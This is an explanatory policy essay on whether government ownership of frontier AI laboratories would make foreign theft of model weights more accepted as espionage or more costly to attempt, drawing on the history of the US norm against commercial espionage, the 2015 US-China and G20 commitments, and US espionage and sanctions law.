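# How government ownership of frontier AI would change the legitimacy of espionage against it

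## How spying on governments came to be treated differently from spying on companies

Espionage is the secret collection of information that someone else wants to keep. Governments spy on one another's ministries, armies and weapons programs, and they tolerate a great deal of the same in return. They treat theft from companies differently. In 2015 the United States and China, and then the G20 group of large economies, declared that states should not steal business secrets by computer to help their own firms. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them, falls between these two categories because private companies build it but governments treat it as a matter of national security.

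Suppose a rival state's intelligence service hacks an American AI company and copies the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without paying for the research behind it. The US government would call the copying theft and could charge the hackers with a crime. Now suppose the government nationalizes the company, and a year later the same hackers copy the next model's weights. The engineers and the loss are the same, but the victim is now a government program, and intelligence services exist to spy on government programs. Other states, and the United States itself, might no longer regard the theft as unacceptable.

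Model theft is the copying of a model's weights, or of the secret methods for training it, without permission. It differs from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, copying some abilities without taking the weights. Political espionage is the secret collection of information by a state for its own security or foreign policy. Commercial espionage is the secret collection of information by a state to give its companies an advantage over competitors. Many American writers call this "economic espionage", which is confusing because the term also covers spying on trade negotiators, which the United States does and admits. A government that buys a minority of a laboratory's shares, or signs a contract with it, has not nationalized it.

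An act of espionage is legitimate if other states treat it as normal conduct, even while they try to stop it, so it can be legitimate and still illegal. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (2014) that nearly all hacking from abroad breaks US law, whether the target is the Pentagon or Google, and that nearly all American hacking abroad breaks some other country's law. He also knew of no international law behind the American distinction between spying on governments and spying on companies, and The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) takes the same view. The distinction must therefore rest on something other than law. Adam Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* describes a case in which US officials drew it. Hackers, apparently Chinese, had taken data on 22 million people from the Office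 of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. Although this was a crime, the administration was careful to distinguish it from industrial theft, and James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, even expressed a sort of admiration for the hackers.

### The American debates, from the 1970s to 1996

The distinction rests on a political commitment that states should not steal business secrets to benefit their own companies. This commitment, which can be called the commercial-espionage rule, is recent and has no treaty behind it. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, gave examples of the older practice in *The New Industrial Espionage* (The American Interest, 2014). In 1812 the American merchant Francis Cabot Lowell visited Britain and memorized the workings of the Cartwright loom. By 1980, Hitachi and other Japanese companies were spying repeatedly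 on IBM with their government's support.

The rule against spying to help private companies began as an argument inside the US government about whether to do it. Samuel Rascoff, in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, dates it at least to the Nixon administration, when American carmakers were starting to worry about Japanese competition. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, debated whether intelligence agencies should help American companies. Its head, Gerard Burke, later said that members discussed this "ad nauseam" and agreed that the companies needed support, but decided against providing it because they saw obvious conflicts of interest. A few years later Admiral Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, wanted to reverse this decision, arguing that the economy was as much a national security matter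 as anything else. He dropped the idea after the agency's senior staff protested strongly.

The idea of spying for economic security came back when the Cold War ended, in much more favorable conditions. The CIA had lost its main enemy, and in 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to abolish the agency. Representative Dan Glickman told a 1992 hearing that the decline of American industry probably endangered the country more than the former Russian empire did. Turner, by then retired, made the case again: "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?" The CIA needed a new mission, which gave it a strong bureaucratic reason to agree.

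Robert Gates, then CIA director, testified in 1992 that the agency "does not, and will not, engage in commercial espionage". The Clinton administration conducted its own review and in 1993 opposed spying on foreign corporations for domestic businesses. A bipartisan commission on the intelligence agencies agreed in 1996, writing that the agencies were not to collect foreign firms' proprietary information "to benefit private firms in the United States", in a passage quoted by the national-security law site Lawfare.

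All this was policy and custom. Rascoff notes that until 2014 no statute or executive order contained the rule, outsiders knew of it only from what officials chose to say, and nobody independent could check whether the agencies followed it.

### From the Snowden leaks to the G20

The rule was put in writing in response to a scandal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents suggesting that the agency had spied on Brazil's national oil company, Petrobras, among other businesses. Clapper replied that the United States did collect economic intelligence, but did not steal trade secrets on behalf of American companies or pass them the results. Goldsmith (2013), in *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden*, observed that Clapper had conceded little, since he denied spying on foreign firms to benefit American companies but did not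 deny spying on them for other purposes.

President Obama made the policy binding on January 17, 2014, in The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), or PPD-28. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic data. Under the directive, agencies may collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or friendly countries, and not to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". President Biden repeated the ban almost word for word in The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022). The order was still in effect in September 2025, when staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), on how the agencies were carrying it out.

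A directive to American agencies binds only those agencies, and the Obama administration mostly wanted to restrain China. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and economic espionage. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Evan Burke, 2021), by August 2015 the administration was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington the next month, and Segal thinks the threat of sanctions worked.

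On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced an agreement on commercial cyber theft, referred to here as the 2015 commitment. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists it as one bullet point among many on other subjects. Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", such as trade secrets or confidential business data, in order to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

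The wording of that sentence limits the promise in three ways. It covers only theft by computer, so it does not apply to a bribed engineer who walks out with a hard drive. It covers a government's support for theft only if the government gives that support knowingly. Most importantly, it covers only theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage, so a state that steals the same file for its army has not broken the promise as written.

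Xi's spoken version was broader because it left out the part about commercial purpose. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Taken literally, that would forbid stealing weapons designs too, though probably no one in the Rose Garden took it that way. Burke argues that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security as expected behavior, and that neither explained how to distinguish it from hacking for commercial gain.

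Other governments followed within weeks. Britain reached a similar understanding with China in October. In November the leaders of the G20 (2015), meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" (ICT is information and communications technology) with the same commercial intent. The leaders copied the American and Chinese wording almost exactly, but dropped "knowingly", which makes the sentence stricter, and replaced "will" with "should", which makes it softer. Burke calls the statement a landmark because it committed economic competitors who agreed on little else. But it is one sentence in a paragraph about the Internet economy and has no means of enforcement, and the United States has since accused China of breaking the bilateral promise it came from.

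### Why the United States adopted the rule

Officials usually give the practical reason that the CIA, if it stole a foreign company's designs, would have to choose which American companies got them. George Tenet, CIA director in 2000, told Congress that the agency would quickly "get into a mess" over whether to help the giants, the little guy or everyone. Rascoff grants that the problem is real but doubts that it fully justifies the rule. The officials' favorite example is that the NSA may not spy on Airbus for Boeing, but Boeing has no significant American competitor in its core business that such help would treat unfairly.

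Another common reason given for the rule is that it would be inconsistent for the United States to prosecute foreigners for stealing trade secrets while doing the same. Rascoff has two good answers. The statute for such prosecutions, the Economic Espionage Act, dates from 1996, a couple of decades after the rule. The United States also routinely prosecutes foreign spies while sending out its own.

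Goldsmith (2015) explains the US position by national interest in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*. The United States "doesn't gain much from stealing trade secrets", he writes, because its companies already lead in most technologies, and those companies have a lot to lose when others steal from them. It also has the world's most powerful spying apparatus, which it would like to keep using against governments, trade negotiators and foreign firms of interest to policymakers. A state in that position will want a rule that forbids theft on behalf of particular companies and permits other spying. China, with fewer inventions to protect and more to gain by copying, wanted the reverse. On this account, China is right to complain that the line is self-serving, but Goldsmith sees nothing shameful in that, since states generally promote rules that suit them.

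Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, provide some evidence of how much the United States stands to lose. They compiled publicly disclosed incidents of spying on US firms from 1995 to 2024 and followed the firms afterwards. Revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years. Firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall, which suggests that the thefts did the damage and that the victims were not already in decline. The sample is biased because companies and prosecutors are more likely to disclose large thefts than trivial ones, but even an average loss half as large would be reason enough to want a rule.

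National interest does not fully explain the rule. Rascoff objects that the rule survived for forty years, including periods when the United States would have gained by relaxing it, such as the 1970s, when American carmakers were behind the Japanese. Rascoff adds that other rich countries also had inventions to protect but did not adopt the rule until very recently. Goldsmith could reply that no other country had so much to lose, and Rascoff concedes that this would rescue the theory, but it would not explain Turner's defeat. The national-interest theory fits the years after 2013, when Washington was pressing other governments to accept the rule, much better than it fits the rule's beginnings.

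Rascoff proposes two explanations from inside the agencies for their refusal to steal for business. One draws on the theory of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it deals with. Spies who stole for business would soon take orders from it, and the CIA would become a research department for Boeing, Ford or IBM. Refusing all such work was a way to stay independent. Rascoff has only circumstantial support for this, chiefly that the rule was mainly the CIA's, and industry influenced the CIA less than it did the military's intelligence services. China may be a better example. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, suspects in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025) that Chinese generals whose units hacked Western companies began selling the results, until their teams were working for the highest bidder. Baker admits that this is a guess.

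The other explanation is cultural. CIA officers of the Cold War saw themselves as an elite with a calling, and thought making a company richer was beneath them. Gates liked to quote an officer who was "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company". Foreigners who betray their governments for the United States might feel the same about an American firm's profits. This explanation fits the 1970s well, since the agency's professionals were the ones who stopped Turner, a career naval officer and a stranger to their culture. It also implies that the rule may weaken as the work passes to the NSA, where fewer lives are at stake and, Rascoff expects, lawyers will treat the rule as a text to interpret.

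Both of these accounts concern the side doing the stealing. The CIA's officers were troubled by whom they would be working for, and they seem to have given little thought to whether the foreign victim deserved protection. An officer who steals a model for a state-owned laboratory is not working for a company, so most of that concern no longer applies.

### Who else followed it

Before 2015, very few governments refrained from using their spies to help their businesses. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said in 2014 that the United States was "nearly alone in the world" in doing so. Michael Hayden, another former director, counted four other countries, which Rascoff presumes to be the other Five Eyes members: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Baker counts none, and cites a British law that makes the country's economic well-being a proper aim of intelligence work. They may disagree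 partly about what counts as refraining. The Five Eyes countries hardly spy on one another in any case, because their interception work is too intertwined.

France openly dissented. Pierre Marion, a retired director of its foreign intelligence service, defended espionage against American targets as essential for keeping up with technology and commerce, since allies in defense were also economic competitors. In 2013 the French cabinet defined economic intelligence as gathering and spreading strategic information for the benefit of all economic actors, including companies. Rascoff treats this as official acknowledgment of the practice, but it is weaker evidence than Marion's words because the French term also covers lawful market research. France, an American ally and G20 member, still endorsed the Antalya statement two years later.

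The distinction between spying on governments and spying on companies is recent, and one country drew it largely for its own reasons. Nationalization would move a frontier laboratory from the company side to the government side, and there are three main views on what would follow. The first is that stealing the laboratory's models would become accepted intelligence work, like spying on a weapons program. The second is that attackers would face more serious consequences, because they would be taking on a government directly. The third is that little would change, because rival states already treat the leading laboratories as targets of national importance, whoever owns them.

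## The case that state ownership would make model theft accepted intelligence work

No author seems to have set out the whole argument that nationalization would turn model theft into ordinary spying. Testimony, newspaper columns and research notes supply most of the pieces, which fit together like this:

1. States treat their rivals' government programs as fair targets for espionage.
2. A nationalized laboratory is a government program.
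3. Its owner could therefore no longer call the theft of its models a breach of the commercial-espionage rule.
4. Allies, who spy on government programs themselves, would be less ready to join in penalties.
5. A rival would expect a milder response than it would get for robbing a company, and so would have less reason to hold back.

The claim that government programs are fair targets has the most support. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that intelligence officers traditionally recruited someone inside another government to hand over its classified information. Shedd thought China had departed from this tradition by also pursuing executives, professors and academic researchers. Andrew Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) comes closest to connecting this claim with AI. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University,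 recalled the hope in 2015 that China would limit its hacking to "targets that we deem legitimate" and not steal corporate secrets that could help Chinese industry. Lohn did not say whether a nationalized laboratory would be a legitimate target.

Continuing to sell subscriptions to the public would probably not protect a state-owned laboratory much from espionage. Such a laboratory might resemble a national oil company at least as closely as a weapons program, but the NSA reportedly spied on Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company.

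### Hayden and Clapper on the theft of personnel records

Two American intelligence chiefs expressed the underlying attitude most plainly after the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management. Michael Hayden, a retired director of both the NSA and the CIA, called the theft "honorable espionage work" at a Wall Street Journal event that June, according to The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He said that if he had had the chance to take the equivalent Chinese records, "I would not have thought twice". He thought the United States should be ashamed of failing to protect the files. Benjamin Wittes (2015) agreed completely in *Michael Hayden*, a short post on Lawfare.

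Hayden argued in a column for The Washington Times (2015) that proving China took the records would establish responsibility but not blame, because this was "legitimate state espionage, one government going after another" for information that could help its national security. He did blame China for hacking American industry, because a state against a private company was an unfair fight and because the purpose was commercial gain. Nationalization would remove the unfairness, since the victim would be a government with its own spy agencies. But the government that stole the model could still pass it to its companies, so Hayden's objection to commercial gain could still apply.

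Clapper was still in office when he told a conference on June 25, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. He added that American agencies would not have hesitated either. In September he told the House Intelligence Committee that the OPM breach was not really an attack, because the hackers had copied data without altering or destroying any. The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel chiefs draw distinction between digital espionage and malicious hacks* quotes him calling it "passive intelligence collection activity just like we do". That description would also fit the copying of model weights, which leaves the originals intact.

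Still, personnel records are a poor comparison for a frontier model. They help a rival work out whom to recruit or blackmail, whereas stolen weights give the thief the model's abilities. A closer comparison came up before the Senate Armed Services Committee on September 29, four days after the Obama-Xi announcement. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Senator Joe Manchin asked why the United States had not retaliated when two new Chinese fighter aircraft so closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, agreed that China had stolen information from defense contractors and that the information had helped it develop weapons. Clapper then said that the United States practiced cyber espionage too, and cited the saying about people who live in glass houses. Senator John McCain, the chairman, called this "astounding". Clapper replied that he had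 not said the theft was a good thing, only that both nations did it.

So Clapper's tolerance seems to have extended to the designs of a major weapon, which makes it more relevant to AI. But private contractors had lost the information, so government ownership cannot be why he tolerated the theft. A few minutes later, he also described the 2015 commitment as a promise not to steal for the advantage of Chinese commercial concerns "or their defense industries". That phrase is not in the written text, and it is hard to see how stealing fighter designs could be both normal espionage and a breach of the promise. He may have been speaking loosely. Either way, American tolerance is less certain for weapon designs than for personnel files, and a frontier model is more like a weapon design.

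Hayden also excused theft from targets outside government. In 2016 he described Russia's theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee as "honorable state espionage", according to The Washington Times (2016). His test appears to be whether a foreign intelligence service would naturally want the information, and a private AI laboratory's information might meet that test even without state ownership.

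Both men had run intelligence agencies, and people who have done that have an interest in keeping the trade respectable. Clapper told the House committee that his caution about glass houses was "a personal view", as The District Sentinel noted. Officials also had a tactical reason to say such things in September 2015, when the sanctions on Chinese companies were still undecided. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that they were preparing to justify sanctions. If they conceded that China could fairly spy on the US government, they could punish it for stealing from American companies without looking like hypocrites. If the United States then nationalized its laboratories, China could cite that concession to defend spying on them.

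### Spying on the other side's laboratories

Clapper's glass-houses remark is an argument from reciprocity. A government that spies on foreign state AI programs cannot easily condemn other governments for spying on its own.

The United States would have good reason to spy on a Chinese state program, and China may be moving toward one. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, lists early steps: the government has paid up to half the electricity costs of some large data centers, tried to link public and private computing into one national network, and taken away the passports of researchers at the AI company DeepSeek. Mahmood also warns that nationalization could let Chinese researchers tell the intelligence services which American secrets to look for. An American state laboratory could make the same kind of request, and existing presidential orders would permit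 it if the purpose was national security.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws, to identify weaknesses in Chinese networks. The article presumes that the purpose was future offensive operations. The reports concern Chinese networks in general, not the theft of a Chinese model. But if the US government owned the laboratory that made the NSA's hacking tools, Chinese officials would have an obvious answer to any complaint about intrusions into that laboratory.

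The United States might try to avoid this difficulty by condemning only the copying of weights, by anyone, while continuing to spy on China's AI programs in other ways. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year, so American agencies would gain little from running copies of them. They would gain a lot from knowing what those models can do and what the Chinese government plans to do with them. This narrower rule would be as self-serving as Goldsmith thinks the existing one is. It would also be hard to follow, because an intruder with access to a laboratory's computers can often both gather this information and copy the weights, and an agency that wanted to know exactly what a secret model could do would want a copy to test.

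### Whether ownership would attract more theft

State ownership might also make a rival want the model more, apart from any change in what other states accept. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call a rough research note, makes a version of this argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Hadshar and Davidson consider what would happen if Western developers combined into one project. An intruder would have fewer separate security systems to defeat, and perhaps fewer models worth taking. The project would have more money for security than any of several smaller projects, and probably the government's best protection too. They conclude that the project's weights would probably be harder to steal.

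They also expect that China would try harder to steal them, and might start earlier, before the defenses were ready. A very large project could be easier to enter in some ways, because it would have more staff and buildings. They do not know how these effects would balance. They think the added security would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive, because it is in a race with the United States. If they are right, centralization would leave the intelligence services of a few powerful states as the main threat. Those services are more likely than a criminal gang to care what other governments regard as normal.

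Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning depends on the number of projects, though, so it supports few conclusions about ownership alone. If a government bought three laboratories and ran them separately, an intruder would face as many security systems as before, and the models would be no more capable than under private owners. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that the US government could provide government-grade security to private laboratories, or make them pay for it, without buying them. Companies could even merge their projects under government direction and stay privately owned. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and suggests that the government could control the uses that matter for national security with little or no ownership.

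State ownership might still increase the motive for theft, because a government would probably keep more models secret than a company that needs customers. Lohn observed in April 2026 that outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. But Anthropic withheld Mythos as a private company, so secrecy does not depend on state ownership either.

Buying a laboratory would also show rivals how highly the government valued its work, though they may already know. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects rival states to do whatever it takes to get inside the laboratories, whoever owns them. A change of owner alone therefore probably adds little to the desire to steal. If it makes theft more likely, it will mostly be because thieves expect milder consequences.

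### Why accepted spies still face punishment

A state that copied a nationalized laboratory's weights could still be punished, even though Hayden would have done the same. Governments expect their rivals to spy, but they still punish the spies they catch. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and the atomic bomb was a government program. At the conference where Clapper saluted the Chinese, he also said, according to Federal News Network, that such thefts would continue "until there's some kind of penalty". When Manchin pressed for retaliation over the fighter designs, Work answered that the government had a wide variety of ways to impose penalties.

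This reply defeats the strong version of the argument, that accepted theft would have no consequences for the thief. It is weaker against the claim that the consequences would be milder. Clapper himself gave a reason to expect a milder response. CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal* reports his view that spying such as the theft of personnel records lay outside the 2015 commitment and would be difficult to sanction because the United States did it too. But reciprocity was only part of what held the government back. Clapper had other reasons for caution, including the risk of unintended consequences, which would also apply to a theft from a company.

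State ownership would probably change the form of the American response to model theft more than its severity. A government usually answers ordinary espionage by arresting or expelling the people involved, and does not expect the other state to give up spying. When the issue was commercial theft, the United States demanded that China stop and threatened sanctions. It still makes that sort of complaint about AI. In April 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Mahmood called China's methods "illegitimate means of competing". After nationalization, American officials could still complain of theft and the damage it did, but they would find it harder to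 justify calling it illegitimate.

State ownership would matter most when American officials asked other governments for help after a theft, although this is the least certain part of the argument and nobody seems to have studied it. At present the United States can hold the other G20 members to their 2015 declaration against stealing intellectual property to help their own companies. They have made no such declaration about spying on one another's governments, and most of them do it. If a hostile state stole a government-owned model, an ally might still agree to sanctions, since the thief could use the model against the ally's own networks. But the ally would be acting out of fear for its own security, because the thief would have broken no G20 commitment unless it had stolen the model to help its companies.

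## The case that state ownership would raise the cost of stealing a model

The case that nationalization would deter theft rests on a government's ability to respond directly when its own model is stolen, with prison sentences, sanctions or military force. A company that loses a model to a foreign intelligence service can sue, complain in public and ask its government for help. State ownership could bring harsher criminal law, counterintelligence agencies with a direct duty to protect the laboratory, retaliation by the state as the injured party, and fear among attackers that an intrusion would escalate. Protection by counterintelligence agencies is probably the strongest of these reasons. Criminal law is a weaker reason than it looks, and some American laws might protect a model less after the government bought it.

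### Which American laws would still apply

Congress wrote some of the relevant statutes to protect national defense and others to protect business. No court seems to have applied any of them to the theft of a government-owned AI model, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of their wording.

| Law | A company's model | A government's model |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, theft to benefit a foreign government | Applies | Probably applies |
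| Economic Espionage Act, other trade-secret theft | Applies | Doubtful if the model has no link to commerce |
| Espionage Act | Applies if the model relates to national defense | Same test, but easier to meet |
| Atomic Energy Act | Applies only to nuclear secrets | Applies only to nuclear secrets |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Applies | Probably applies to a state-owned corporation; doubtful for an agency |
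| Trade remedies | Available if the theft harms US commerce | Hard to use if the government sells nothing |

Under section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors need not show any link to commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), and the benefit to the foreign government can be strategic or tactical as well as economic. The section therefore already covers theft for a foreign army, which the commercial-espionage rule does not.

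But a government-owned model would have to count as a trade secret. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the act require that a trade secret have economic value because it is secret, and that its owner take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights would probably qualify even if the government never sold access to them, because potential value counts and someone else could make money from them. The owner must be a "person or entity" with title to the secret or a license to it. The definitions leave unclear whether a federal agency is an entity, but nothing in them excludes one.

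Section 1832, which covers theft for anyone's economic benefit and carries up to ten years, is more likely to stop applying under state ownership. The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A state laboratory that worked only for the military might not meet that requirement, though one that still sold subscriptions would. Congress loosened the requirement after an appeals court held in 2012 that an earlier version covered only products meant for the market, so a prosecutor could argue that the military laboratory's secrets are covered too. This would hardly matter in a case of foreign espionage, because section 1831 would apply and carries a longer sentence.

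The Espionage Act has harsher penalties. Anyone who passes national defense information to a foreign government, with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, can go to prison for life under the U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*. A court can impose the death penalty if the information directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or a "major weapons system", among other things. Gathering defense information without passing it on carries up to ten years in prison, according to LSU law school's edition of the *Espionage Act*.

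So the maximum sentence could rise from 15 years in prison to life or the death penalty. But the increase depends on what the information is about, and a private laboratory's work can qualify too. The U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter protects research laboratories that the United States owns or controls. It also protects any place where someone develops materials "for use in time of war" under a government contract, which might already describe parts of a private AI company. In 1941 the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to include "related activities of national preparedness", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). The information does not have to be classified. Nationalization would still make a conviction easier, because officials would probably classify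 the weights, and courts tend to defer to officials about what counts as defense information.

A longer sentence may not deter a foreign state. Prosecutors have historically used these statutes almost exclusively against people who had access to secrets and gave them to foreign agents, and against foreign agents who were in the United States at the time. An officer who copies the weights from a desk in Shanghai will probably never stand trial under any of them. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions over stolen company secrets often fall short when the thieves are overseas. The prospect of life in prison rather than 15 years is most likely to affect the laboratory's own staff. That has some value because a rival may need an insider, but the punishment would fall on the insider and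 not on the state that recruited them.

The Atomic Energy Act severely punishes espionage, but state ownership would not bring an ordinary language model under it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on Restricted Data to help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, and so can a person who acquires it for that purpose. (Congress removed the death penalty in 1969.) The definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* covers only nuclear subjects: weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. A model that could reproduce secret bomb designs might fall within that definition, whether a government or a company owned it. The act's purposes, as GovInfo publishes them, include control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others", so Congress deliberately made that control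 independent of ownership. It could do the same for AI without taking ownership of any laboratory.

Nationalization could remove some protection under the laws that authorize sanctions. The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of "trade secrets of United States persons". A foreign company on the list must face at least five of twelve sanctions, such as a freeze on its American property or a ban on large loans, unless the president waives them in the national interest. The Act defines a United States person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone in the United States, and the definition does not mention government agencies.

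Whether the act applied would therefore depend on the form of the takeover. If the government bought all of a laboratory's shares and left the corporation standing, the corporation would still be an entity organized under American law. If the government absorbed the laboratory into the Department of Defense, the act might no longer apply, although its definition of "entity" includes any "other organization" and a government lawyer could argue that this covers the department. The government could also own the laboratory and hire a contractor to run it, as it does at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The contractor's own secrets would probably qualify. The government first used the act in February 2026, to punish a Russian broker over hacking tools that an American contractor had built exclusively for the United States and its allies, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian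 Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The act expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it, which may be before any laboratory is nationalized.

An older provision in the U.S. Code lets the president freeze the property of foreigners who benefit from the cyber theft of technologies "developed by United States persons". A model that a company had finished before the takeover would remain covered, because a change of owner does not change who developed it. Later models would raise the question of whether government employees, most of them American citizens, count as developers in their own right.

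Neither of these sanctions laws allows restrictions on imported goods, so the government would have to use trade law to impose them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits tariffs against foreign practices that burden US commerce. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 permits the exclusion of imports that benefit from unfair methods and injure an American industry. A government that never sold its model would have trouble showing a commercial injury of its own. It might show that the stolen model had helped foreign firms undercut other American businesses, but that would take more steps to prove.

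A president could still use general emergency powers over foreign property, which do not depend on who owned the secret. In the Russian case, the Treasury also relied on a separate executive order. But nationalization may not bring a model under much tougher law, because the toughest statutes can already reach some private models, and the statutes in doubt are those that put pressure on companies abroad.

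### Counterintelligence with a duty to protect the laboratory

Protection is the more convincing mechanism because it works against thieves no court can reach. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state. Arnold is a political scientist who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, but here he argues for more of it. He cites findings by the consultancy Gladstone AI that attackers could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone. The FBI investigates such spying, but its successes have tended to come after the spy was already inside, as with the indictment of a man who allegedly plotted to steal AI technology from Google.

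A government that owned the laboratory could order security measures that it now has to negotiate. It could require security clearances, watch for employees with unexplained money or foreign contacts, and station counterintelligence officers in the building. Its agencies would be responsible for protecting the program, and they could not tell Congress after a theft that security had been the company's job. An attacker would have to spend more, wait longer and accept a lower chance of success. Investigators with full access to the laboratory's records would also have a better chance of identifying the attacker.

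Arnold agrees with Hadshar and Davidson that the government could strengthen security without buying the laboratories. He proposes that private laboratories with high-risk models use government-audited data centers and vetted staff, with the FBI's counterintelligence division involved. A classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He says a full program like the Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. Ownership might still bring these protections sooner, since companies with investors and customers have reasons to resist slow and expensive security.

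Government ownership has not been reliable protection in the past, either. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under wartime secrecy, but the Soviet Union still got the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies and copied it for its first test. The project needed scientists too badly to be selective about them, and a government AI program in a race would have the same problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of CIA documents that reportedly exposed the agency's hacking techniques. Like model weights, those techniques were valuable digital secrets, and they were held by an agency that specializes in secrecy. It seems safe to say that state protection would make theft harder than it is at a typical technology company, but not that it would stop a capable intelligence service.

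### Retaliation by the injured state

When a company is the victim, its government has to decide whether to respond on its behalf. The company may not want it to, and may say as little as possible about the theft to protect its share price or its sales in the thief's country. If the government owned the laboratory, officials would learn of the theft directly and the loss would be the government's own. They would also have their own reputation to protect, because a state that didn't respond to a theft from its most important program might invite another.

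Ownership would not give the government any new ways to respond to theft, though. It can already use sanctions, expulsions and its own hackers on a company's behalf, and it has become more willing to treat theft from companies as a security matter. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first use of the 2022 act as a response to theft from "a U.S. company", even though the stolen tools were for government use. If officials would treat the theft of a private frontier model as a national loss, nationalization would add little deterrence.

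State ownership could also make a government less willing to respond publicly to a theft. An accusation can reveal how the government traced the intrusion, and its agencies may care more about protecting those methods than about naming the culprit. A trial creates a similar difficulty, although judges in Economic Espionage Act cases can issue orders to keep the secrets out of public view. And an administration that had bought a laboratory at great expense, partly to make it secure, would be embarrassed to announce that the model had been stolen.

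### Fear of escalation

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a more dramatic reason for attackers to hold back. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* is about joint work between private AI companies and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, several of which maintain American nuclear weapons. It is not about nationalization. In one such partnership, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers, but OpenAI remains a private company.

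The argument is that American officials could plausibly mistake the theft of a model for reconnaissance of nuclear systems. Classified weapons systems run on closed networks, but the systems around them, where scientists train models, prepare data and share files, are often less restricted. An intruder who wanted only commercial AI secrets could come across information about nuclear work there, and officials who detected the intrusion would not know what the intruder was after. A theft that would normally draw a measured response, or none because nobody was sure who had done it, might then bring retaliation "without some of the usual brakes in the decision-making process". A rival that understands this has to weigh the risk of such retaliation before it breaks in.

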